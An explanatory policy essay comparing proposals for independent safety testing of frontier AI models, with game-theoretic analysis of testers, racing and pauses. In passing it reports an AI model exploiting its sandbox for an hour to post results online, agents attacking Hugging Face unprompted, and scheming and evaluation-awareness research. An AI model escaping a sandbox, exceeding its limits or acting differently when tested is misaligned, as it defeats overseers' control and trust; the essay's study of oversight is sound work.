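# Industry-only safety testing versus independent oversight of frontier AI models

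## The proposals and what separates them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI in the United States, and a few firms in China. A company normally tests such a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before releasing it, then largely decides for itself how much to publish about the results. In 2026 the heads of several of the largest American companies came to agree that somebody other than the maker should do some of this checking, but they disagreed about who. Musk wants rival companies to test each other's models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants outside evaluators with desks inside each company. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a new standards body that would get most of its money from the industry and answer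 to the US government.

### What a safety test looks for

Some tests measure what a model could do for someone who meant harm, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities or giving real help with making a biological weapon. Others examine how the model behaves on its own, including whether it deceives the people running it and whether it stays within the limits they set. Hassabis's July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, calls for both kinds, with rigorous evaluation of cyber and biological capabilities and tests for signs of deception or attempts to get around safety guardrails.

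Deception is the hardest of these to picture as a test. Apollo Research, which specialises in it, uses the word "scheming" for an AI that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows this to a question a tester can try to answer, namely whether the model ever attempts to subvert the mechanisms that align and control it, or those that will control its successor. One complication is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that can tell may behave differently during the test, which would make a clean result weaker evidence that it does not scheme.

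*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that overstepped its limits. The company gave the model conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment, and one of them pointed to the code-sharing site GitHub. The model was running in a sandbox, a sealed environment without access to the wider internet. It spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox, then posted the result on GitHub. OpenAI paused deployment of the model and developed new safeguards.

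OpenAI found that problem in its own trials, so it is a case of self-testing, in which a company tests the safety of a model it built. Cross-lab testing, in which a competing AI company does the same work, requires an agreement between the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that a deal between the two companies to probe each other's models got as far as contracts and then lapsed.

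An outside evaluator is a person or body that tests or reviews a model or a company and is neither the developer nor a competitor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is mentioned most often in this debate and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports on its own models. An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, which makes it different from a test of one model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes roughly this kind of work, in which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. For example, an auditor checking the claim that a model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally would need the company's records, because questioning the model would not settle the matter.

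What a tester can see matters as much as who the tester is. With black-box access, testers can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's internal parameters and activity. Internal visibility extends to what surrounds the model, such as training data, logs, incident reports, unreleased models and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although the risks also depend on how developers use and govern the models internally.

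Independence means that the tested company does not control the tester's selection, pay, methods or publication. It is a matter of degree, and a tester may be independent in some of these respects but not others.

### Musk: let the rivals do it

Musk described his plan in a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, which Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. The leading companies would hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security issues. Competitors would get access to a new model a week or two before its release. The government would act only if nobody was working to fix a known security problem.

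Musk argued that rival companies have the expertise to judge whether a model should be released, whereas an official without deep technical understanding would find this "quite difficult". He said the companies could also begin "immediately", and that even six months was a long delay at the industry's current speed. He added that they have a strong motive to examine each other's work closely, and that "competitors can keep each other honest".

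Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information about vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that does not include xAI, so the regular calls would be a modest extension. The early access would be new because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, the Forum's members do not show one another unreleased models.

Musk returned to the idea in more detail on 15 September at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, by 李, gives the fullest account, in Chinese, with a lightly cut transcript. Companies would open a new model's API, the interface outside software uses to send it requests, and competitors would run their own safety tools against it. Musk's main argument was that nobody should grade their own homework. A developer that keeps tuning a model against the same tests may end up with one that has learned to pass them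 but is no safer, and several teams with different tools are harder to satisfy by accident. He compared this to proofreading, where writers stop noticing their own mistakes.

One risk for a company is that a rival with early access will copy its model. Musk proposed auditing the logs, where an attempt to train a competing model on the outputs should leave traces. He also suggested making the safety tools open source. As a precedent, he cited the American film industry, which set up its own ratings system when threatened with government censorship.

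Musk wanted a wide group of companies to take part. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies", and *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (澎湃新闻, 2026) reports that he also included his own company, xAI. He said none of this required a meeting of the United Nations. But he had become less opposed to government involvement since July, and now accepted that more regulation might prove necessary over time, perhaps including a body set up by Congress.

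The point about expertise seems hard to dispute, since the people who build frontier models know a good deal about how such models fail. The plan is weaker on access. A week or two at an API would give a rival only black-box access to a nearly finished product, and so almost no information about how the maker trained the model or what the model did inside the company beforehand. Abdullahi (2026), in *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan*, calls the arrangement an independent safety checkpoint. The tester is independent in the sense that the tested company does not employ it, but a competitor may not be disinterested.

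### Amodei: put outsiders inside

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that AI companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that summer without anyone asking them to. By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, with third parties confirming that they had done so. This did not mean halting training. The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

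The first step is to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with access close to that of its own staff. They would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. He committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for anyone else and asked governments to require it of the other frontier companies.

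His reason is that self-reporting has limits. Anthropic's published reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", in a sentence that Ball (2026) singled out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Readers can check what a report contains, but they have no way of knowing what it leaves out. Musk has a different worry, that the maker will fail to see its own mistakes, and outside testers with API access may well help with that. Amodei is concerned about what the maker sees but doesn't report, and to address that, outsiders must be able to look at the same material as the maker.

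The terms he offered follow from this. Ough wrote in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (2026) that the evaluators would have desks and access badges, would be able to see the company's training and safety procedures, and could publish their key findings, including what access they had or had not received, without editorial control from Anthropic. Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) that their access would match that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams.

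Evaluators had been asking for something like it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outsiders often used to see only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Some of the worst risks can arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for instance on whether the company monitors every use.

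In the second step, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Such limits could amount to a coordinated pause, in which several companies agree to stop or slow a specified kind of AI development for a time. Amodei conceded that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. The last step extends the effort to authoritarian governments. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, he considered a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible agreement. Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

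Sam Altman of OpenAI called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would do the same, without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The update also mentions a White House accord on outside evaluation that Anthropic had signed. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

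Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to put at least $1 billion into building capacity over five years. Anthropic also holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It is unclear how evaluators could remain financially independent of that company if it is also a main source of funds.

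### Hassabis: a standards body

Hassabis published his plan on 14 July, two months before Amodei's and soon after the US government had shown that it could stop a release at will. In June an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

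A standards body is an organisation, run by industry or overseen by government, that sets tests and checks members against them. Hassabis models his proposed AI standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI body would set benchmarks for determining which models count as frontier models, and update its evaluations perhaps every quarter. It would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories where national security is at stake. Companies would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, every frontier model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States, whatever its country of origin and whether it was open or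 closed. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the companies.

He recognized the risk that companies would train their models to pass the tests. Companies would help develop the early evaluations, so the body should eventually develop enough skill to write its own and keep them secret. It might also encourage a market of third-party auditors. He told Axios that independent experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

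Executives welcomed the proposal. Altman and Musk both called it "thoughtful", and Musk considered it a good starting point for discussion. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who directs the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise route to mandatory ones, with independent audits of whether companies had met the standards. Other critics pointed to FINRA itself, which has long faced complaints that it is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Kahn relays a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering such a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helping to develop the proposal.

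By mid-September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, reports that the talks grew out of Hassabis's essay and predated that month's alarm over AI safety. Hassabis had hoped the body would be operating by the end of the year.

### Five questions

These plans overlap too much to be divided into industry and outsider proposals. Musk praised Hassabis's framework and said that Amodei was right, though he later explained that he meant the size of the danger, not the whole plan. Amodei's second step is for companies to coordinate with each other, and his third may involve a standards body. Before Hassabis published his framework, Amodei had also called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration with the power to block unsafe models. Hassabis's framework combines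 industry money with a mostly independent board and a government that can eventually enforce the result. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found in July that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis already agreed on a rough framework, with outside scrutiny before release and a body able to limit access to dangerous systems.

The differences are clearer in the answers to five narrower questions: who tests, who pays, what the testers can see, who may publish, and who can stop a release. The last question is easy to neglect. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", meaning tools such as measurement standards and a duty to fix the problems the tests find.

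As the table shows, the plan for embedded evaluators gives them strong access and freedom to publish, but no veto. The standards body would eventually have something close to a veto, but Hassabis says little about access beyond the model itself or about who may publish the results. Musk's plan would require the least of the companies and could start soonest, but it leaves the decision to release a model with the company that made it. None of the three proposals, as stated, gives the same tester deep access, freedom to publish and the power to stop a release.

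| | Who tests | Who pays | What they can see | Who may publish | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-testing alone | The maker | The maker | Everything the company has | The maker, which chooses what to include | The maker, unless the government intervenes |
| Musk's cross-lab testing (July and September) | Competing companies, with their own tools | Not stated | The model through its API, for a week or two before release | Rivals would raise the alarm; no stated rule on publishing | The maker; government only as a last resort |
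| Embedded evaluators, as proposed by Amodei (September) | Outside teams such as METR | Unsettled; Anthropic is funding some of the capacity | Roughly what the company's own risk-assessment staff see | The evaluators, without the company's editorial control | The maker; evaluators verify and report |
| Standards body, as proposed by Hassabis (July) | The body, with federal agencies, national laboratories and possibly third-party auditors | Mostly industry | The model, up to 30 days before release; internal access not stated | Not stated for test results; companies encouraged to publish model cards | The maker at first; later a model must pass to enter the US market |

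## What incentives predict about rival testers and hired auditors

Musk and Amodei both think a company is a poor judge of its own model. Musk expects a competitor to judge it better because the competitor wants to find flaws. The case for outside evaluators rests on the opposite view of motive, that a tester who wants a particular result will tend to get it.

### Why a rival might search hard

The argument for cross-lab testing is that rival companies know how frontier models fail and gain when they find a fault in a competitor's model. Supposedly, they will therefore search hard, so a model that passes their tests deserves some trust.

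Rivals are mostly competent to test each other's models, but their experience comes from similar systems. If the companies train their models in similar ways, competitors may miss the same flaws that the maker never thought to look for. Black-box access limits rivals further, and a maker is probably less willing to open its internal records to competitors than to anyone else. More goodwill would not easily remove these limits on cross-lab testing.

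The premise about gain is weaker. Suppose a company reports a fault in a rival's model and the rival delays its release by a month. Every other competitor also benefits, including those that spent nothing on testing, so each has some reason to leave the testing to others. The tester's own products may also have the fault, in which case publicizing it would invite awkward questions about them.

However, shared danger gives rivals a reason to test each other's models carefully. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that compete for a commercial prize while a catastrophe at any one of them would wipe out what they all have at stake. Each company counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. Similarly, a competitor should have a real interest in catching a catastrophic flaw, but a smaller one than everyone has together.

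Even a motivated rival may search in the wrong places. Its gain depends largely on how bad the fault looks, so it has more reason to look for vivid failures that can be shown in a screenshot. It gains less from studying whether a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested, which is slow work with unclear results.

Abdullahi reports that Musk's September version would use a shared "test harness", a common set of safety evaluations for companies to run on each other's models. That would make false accusations harder, because a model's maker could run the same tests, but it would also let the maker prepare for them. Testers would therefore have to do most of their searching for problems with their own private tools, whose results the maker would find hardest to verify.

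### Why a hired tester might not

The case for outside testers assumes that a stake in the result distorts the test. The clearest example is an auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits.

If a hired auditor reports a serious flaw, the client may hire somebody else next year. If it passes the model and the flaw comes out later, its reputation suffers and other clients may leave. Suppose the contract is worth $10 million and a bad report carries a 50% chance of losing it. The expected loss from reporting the flaw is $5 million. Suppose also that a public failure would cost the auditor $40 million, but there is only a 10% chance that anybody will discover the flaw and trace it back to the audit. The expected loss from passing the model is then $4 million, so the auditor has a financial incentive to pass it.

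These figures are invented, but they illustrate that an auditor can more easily risk losing a client when it has hundreds of others, and has more reason to avoid mistakes when they quickly become public. Frontier AI looks unfavourable on both counts, because there are only a handful of companies to work for and a flaw such as a tendency to deceive might stay hidden for a long time.

An auditor can favour a client without lying, by leaning slightly towards the client in dozens of small judgements, such as when to stop testing and whether an odd transcript counts as a finding. The same prediction applies to other industries. Carmakers in Europe long chose and paid the laboratories that certified their emissions, and a field experiment in Gujarat, India, tested what happens when pollution auditors no longer depend on the factories they inspect.

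Removing the fee would not remove every stake evaluators have in the results. Huamani (2026) notes in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that embedded evaluators would even carry company laptops. People who work beside a team for a year may also come to like it or hope to join it.

An evaluator's convictions can matter as well as its incentives. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some third-party evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and many of whose members regard advanced AI as a grave danger. If such ties biased an evaluator, they would presumably lead it to raise too many alarms, the same kind of mistake a hostile competitor would make, even if the evaluator were entirely independent of the company.

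The premise seems right, but testers with no stake at all are hard to find, because the people who know enough to test a frontier model generally work in the field or care a great deal about how it turns out. It may be more practical to know which way a tester is likely to be biased and take that into account when reading its verdict.

### What a verdict is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to do this. It combines how common flaws are with how often a tester flags flawed and sound models:

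chance of a flaw after a flag = (flawed models flagged) ÷ (all models flagged)

The same calculation works for a pass. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw. A neutral tester flags 80% of the flawed models and 10% of the sound ones. A hostile rival flags 95% of the flawed models but also exaggerates, flagging 50% of the sound ones. An auditor anxious to keep its client flags 30% of the flawed models and 2% of the sound ones. The table shows the results for these made-up rates.

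| Tester | Flawed models flagged (of 200) | Sound models flagged (of 800) | Chance of a flaw after a flag | Chance of a flaw after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tester | 160 | 80 | 67% | 5% |
| Hostile rival | 190 | 400 | 32% | 2% |
| Anxious auditor | 60 | 16 | 79% | 15% |

A pass from the hostile rival is strong evidence of safety, since only 10 of the 410 models it passes are flawed. Its flag is weak evidence of a flaw, raising the chance of one only from 20% to 32%. When the auditor flags a model, there very probably is a flaw, because the auditor has so much to lose by reporting one. Its usual verdict is a pass, which it gives to 924 of 1,000 models, but a pass is less informative than a flag because it lowers the chance of a flaw only from 20% to 15%.

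This is a slight problem for Musk's plan, which has competitors "raising the alarm", because on these numbers their silence would be more informative than their alarms.

The more often a rival flags sound models, the weaker its flag is as evidence. If the rival flagged 20% of sound models instead of 50%, the chance of a flaw after a flag would rise to about 54%. A rival can also support its complaint with evidence, such as the exact inputs that caused the failure. Suppose the neutral tester then checks every model the rival has flagged, and that the two make their mistakes independently. If the neutral tester confirms the flag, the chance of a flaw is about 79%. If it disagrees, the chance falls to about 10%. Stopping only the models that both flag would catch 76% of flawed models and wrongly stop 5% of sound ones, compared with 80% and 10% for the neutral tester alone.

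It seems sensible for competitors to look for faults and somebody else to judge them. This arrangement suits failures that a second tester can reproduce through an API. It would help less with a complaint that a model seems inclined to deceive, because the dispute would be over what the evidence means.

### How hostile rivals could turn lenient

In the table, the rival's hostility is fixed. But under Musk's plan the companies would test each other repeatedly, and each would soon have its own model tested by a competitor it had criticised, because new models come out often. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted in July that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all released new models within the past month.

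Suppose a harsh report is worth 4 units to the company that writes it and costs the target 10. Suppose also that companies give a loss in the next round 90% of the weight of a loss today. If the target retaliates once, the first company loses the equivalent of 9 units for a gain of 4. It does better to go easy, and so does its competitor. The two need not agree on anything or even discuss it. Each only has to notice that the other can hit back. (Repeated dealings can also help companies keep useful promises, such as a promise to pause.)

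Some leniency would help by reducing false alarms, but it would also let more real flaws through. If hostile rivals became as lenient as the anxious auditor, the chance of a flaw after a pass would rise from 2% to 15%. Readers who still thought of the companies as bitter enemies would keep treating a pass as near proof of safety.

Personal hostility between rival testers does little to stop them from going easy on each other. Musk and Altman have fought online and in court over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company, yet Musk told *The Economist* that they would talk if they had to and "set aside our personal differences". His plan could hardly start without that cooperation, and it is hard to say at what point it would become leniency.

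Publishing the reports would help, because a company that passes a dangerous model may have to explain itself later. But this only works if the danger comes to light, and a signed public report also shows the tested company exactly whom to punish.

Using several testers makes it harder to hide a flaw, since all of them would have to keep quiet. Three testers as timid as the anxious auditor would together catch about two thirds of flawed models, if they worked independently. But three hostile rivals would together flag seven out of every eight sound models. Adding testers therefore helps counter leniency but worsens the effects of hostility, unless somebody neutral reviews the complaints.

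Random assignment weakens the threat of retaliation. If nine companies, roughly the number on Musk's list, draw lots each round to decide who tests whom, a company that has received a harsh report has only a one-in-eight chance of testing its critic in the next round. The expected loss from retaliation falls from 9 units to about 1, so an honest harsh report is worthwhile again. But a company with a long memory could wait until it is assigned its critic, which would raise the expected loss to a little over 5 units, still more than the gain of 4. The lottery would work better if the testers were anonymous, but anonymity is difficult to combine with signed reports.

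All three remedies need someone to draw the lots, hold the reports and decide when to publish them. The companies can't easily do this themselves without bringing back the problem the remedies are meant to solve, so cross-lab testing would probably need an independent body to keep its testers hostile enough to be useful.

### What a rival learns by testing

A rival that tests an unreleased model also finds out how good it is. Auditing the logs, as Musk suggests, might catch an attempt to copy the model, but it can't stop the rival from learning that its competitor is ahead or nearly level. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that this knowledge can itself be dangerous.

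In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability decides the race, and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

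The danger depends on what the teams know when they choose their safety levels. Armstrong and his co-authors consider three cases and look for a Nash equilibrium in each, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

*No team knows any team's capability, including its own.* A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, the team chooses complete safety.

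When each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the fewest safety precautions because they have no other way to win.

When every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to 1, which is just low enough that the runner-up gains nothing by taking more risk to overtake it. A close race is very dangerous because *s* shrinks with the gap.

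With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give a probability of disaster of zero in the first case, 33% in the second and 42% in the third. The paper became well known for this result, which shows that more information can increase the danger.

This doesn't always hold, though. It is always at least as safe for teams to know nobody's capability, including their own, but AI companies know roughly how good their own models are. Early access would therefore move them from knowing only their own capability towards knowing everyone's. That can reduce the danger when enmity is low and cutting corners gives a large advantage. With two teams and both *e* and μ at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when all capabilities are public.

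### Would early access make the race more dangerous?

Giving a rival a week or two of early access probably has little effect on the model being tested, because its maker has nearly finished it and release would soon reveal its abilities anyway. The greater risk is that the tester rushes its own next model. A company that learns it is almost level with a competitor might skip its last two weeks of safety tests to release first. Early access would also reveal more if it covered models that companies keep for internal use, since rivals might otherwise learn nothing about them for months.

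Companies seem to react to this sort of news. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

Later models disagree about whether such news makes a race more dangerous. The better team always wins in Armstrong's model, so in a close race a tiny sacrifice of safety can decide everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They model two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and the chance that the first state wins is

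e^(*mk*₁) ÷ (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

where e is the mathematical constant (not enmity), *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' performance levels, and *m* is how decisive a lead is. A lead of half a point gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* = 1 and a 99% chance when *m* = 10.

States that learn there is a wide gap between them and a rival compete less, while those that learn the gap is narrow cut back sharply on safety. Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge.

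The risk of giving rivals early access therefore depends largely on how decisive the AI race is. Four companies releasing new models within a month suggests that no single release could settle it. But if AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI, a small lead might compound into a large one, which is the scenario that worries Amodei. Early access for rivals would then be riskier.

People may take more risks when they can see that they are losing. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their risk of a setback. People chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and more often after their opponent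 had just chosen it. These findings come from an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, after neither of the study's preregistered hypotheses was supported. Players could always see each other's progress, so the experiment can't show whether hiding it would have made them more careful. Still, the results suggest that a company that learns it is behind needs the closest scrutiny.

A safety warning can also suggest that a laboratory is ahead. In Ding's model, one laboratory has verifiable evidence that its AI is dangerous and decides whether to publish it. Publishing helps defenders and gives the competitor a reason for caution by showing that the hazard is real. But advanced laboratories are more likely to find dangerous abilities, so the warning is also evidence of a lead. If that evidence is strong enough, the competitor sometimes speeds up. Laboratories with the most valuable leads have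 the most to lose from this, so they publish less often.

Cross-lab testing has a clear advantage, because the maker could no longer choose to keep the hazard from its competitors. The drawback is that a rival with API access could see how advanced the maker's model was. Under the payoffs in Ding's model, a competitor that could observe a laboratory's progress directly would speed up whenever that laboratory was ahead.

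Ding finds that adding a confidential reporting channel to public warnings can greatly reduce how often each public warning sets off a chase. An outside evaluator could be such a channel if it shared the details with the people who need to fix the problem but not with competitors. Giving the evaluator full freedom to publish would partly undo this benefit. An embedded evaluator sees unreleased models, so a frank public report on those models' abilities could reveal more to rivals than two weeks of API access would.

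Seeing a rival's progress sooner may sometimes benefit everyone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time and respond to each other, whereas the teams in Armstrong's model choose once. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed, and both companies would benefit from keeping to that pace. If each sees the other's progress only after a delay *L*, one can race ahead unnoticed and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). With a delay of six months and *g* at one half, that lead is three months of progress at full speed. At intermediate levels of risk, the companies can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking each company's internal research. Giving an evaluator access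 two weeks before release would shorten it by only two weeks.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. News that a competitor is close gives each company a reason to cut corners on safety if they are simply racing, but it lets them catch a company that is cheating if they are trying to hold each other to a slower pace.

Gan also considers what would happen if every company published its capability findings at once. No company could get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In the paper's illustrative example, three racing companies get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, while under a common rule it would take 69 months. This result doesn't support early access, because API testing shows a rival how good a model is but not how to build it, so the rival still has to catch up and has reason to hurry.

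Better testing alone does little to remove that hurry. Gan assumes a scenario in which racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Making every company spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers that chance to about 54%, while a common limit on speed lowers it to about 4%. On those numbers, audits that push companies to take more care would still be worth having, but each company would gain as much as before from arriving first.

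## Whether companies can agree to pause and keep to it

If a common speed limit would reduce the danger as much as Gan's figures suggest, the leading companies should want one, but each would do even better if the others slowed down while it secretly carried on. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond as saying that the American companies feel locked in a prisoner's dilemma with one another and, to a lesser extent, with China.

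### When cheating pays

Suppose a pause runs in three-month periods. A company earns R in each period when every company keeps the pause, and P in each period of open racing. P is smaller than R because racing endangers them all. If the company secretly trains new models while the others wait, it earns T, which is more than R, so no company would keep a pause that lasted only one period.

A longer pause can survive because the others may find out. Let q be the chance per period that they do, after which every company races for good. Let d be the weight a company gives to the next period compared with this one. Keeping the pause indefinitely is worth R/(1 − d). The value of cheating, V, satisfies

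V = T + d[(1 − q)V + qP/(1 − d)]

because the cheat collects T now and then either gets away with it again or falls back to open racing. Solving for V and comparing the two values shows that the pause holds if

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) ÷ (d(R − P))

The table gives this threshold for some invented payoffs, with R = 3 and P = 1.

| Weight on the next period (d) | Threshold if cheating pays 5 | Threshold if cheating pays 9 |
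|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 67% | No pause can hold |

With T = 5, a patient company will keep the pause even if its rivals would need nine periods on average to catch it breaking the pause, while an impatient company will keep it only if it expects to be caught within a period or two.

AI that helps build better AI raises T, because a secret lead might compound, and lowers d, because a company that expects somebody to win the race soon has little reason to care what happens afterwards. A pause is therefore hardest to keep in the situation where Amodei wants one. Money may have a similar effect. The Associated Press reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking share offerings, although OpenAI had put its own off for the year.

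Under these rules, a single false accusation also ends the pause. If the chance of a false accusation in each period is f, the threshold in the T = 5 column rises by 2f. At d = 0.9, a 5% chance raises it from 11% to 21%, and even a pause that every company kept would last only 20 periods on average. A milder penalty than permanent racing would let the pause resume after a mistake, but it would deter cheating less.

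Meeting the threshold makes a pause possible but does not guarantee it, because a company that expects the others to race should still race. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, called on all laboratories to stop their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because none of them could be confident the others would follow.

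Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz also quotes, denies that this is a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks frontier research has become so dangerous that it is irrational for any company to continue, and that each company that stops makes it easier for the next. On that view, T (the payoff from continuing while others pause) has fallen below R (the payoff when everyone pauses), and a pause needs no policing. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives him some support. It reports that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models at what its leaders called "a real competitive cost". But stopping for a while after a scare is easier than observing a limit for years, and a company that rates the danger lower than Irving does will still see an advantage in cheating.

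### Who would notice

Unless Irving is right, a pause requires someone who can detect violations. Rivals already know a little about each other's work because rumours spread, as Ding's example of OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes problem suggests. Musk's plan would add only a look at nearly finished models, and it would not cover models a company keeps for internal use.

Outside evaluators embedded in a company could see more, and Amodei calls embedding them the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. METR did something close to this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help other AI developers. A rival might accept such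 redactions during a pause, since it would need to know whether Anthropic had stopped, not how Anthropic trains its models. But the rival would have to rely on METR's judgment, and METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so evaluators could raise false alarms or miss breaches.

Computing power gives an inspector something more definite to measure, because training a frontier model uses many chips for a long time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how a company allocates its computing power, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well people oversee that work. Embedded evaluators would monitor such numbers.

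The total alone is not very informative, because the same chips can serve customers, run safety experiments or train a successor. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define the work that a limit should cover. They want a definition under which cutting that work slows progress, companies gain little by relabelling it, and experts mostly agree on how to classify it. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work. They treat anything that needs little computing as negligible, which seems reasonable for now but would miss a clever idea that runs on few chips. A limit only on new data centres would miss more, if Hammond is right that recent advances came mostly from further training in existing ones.

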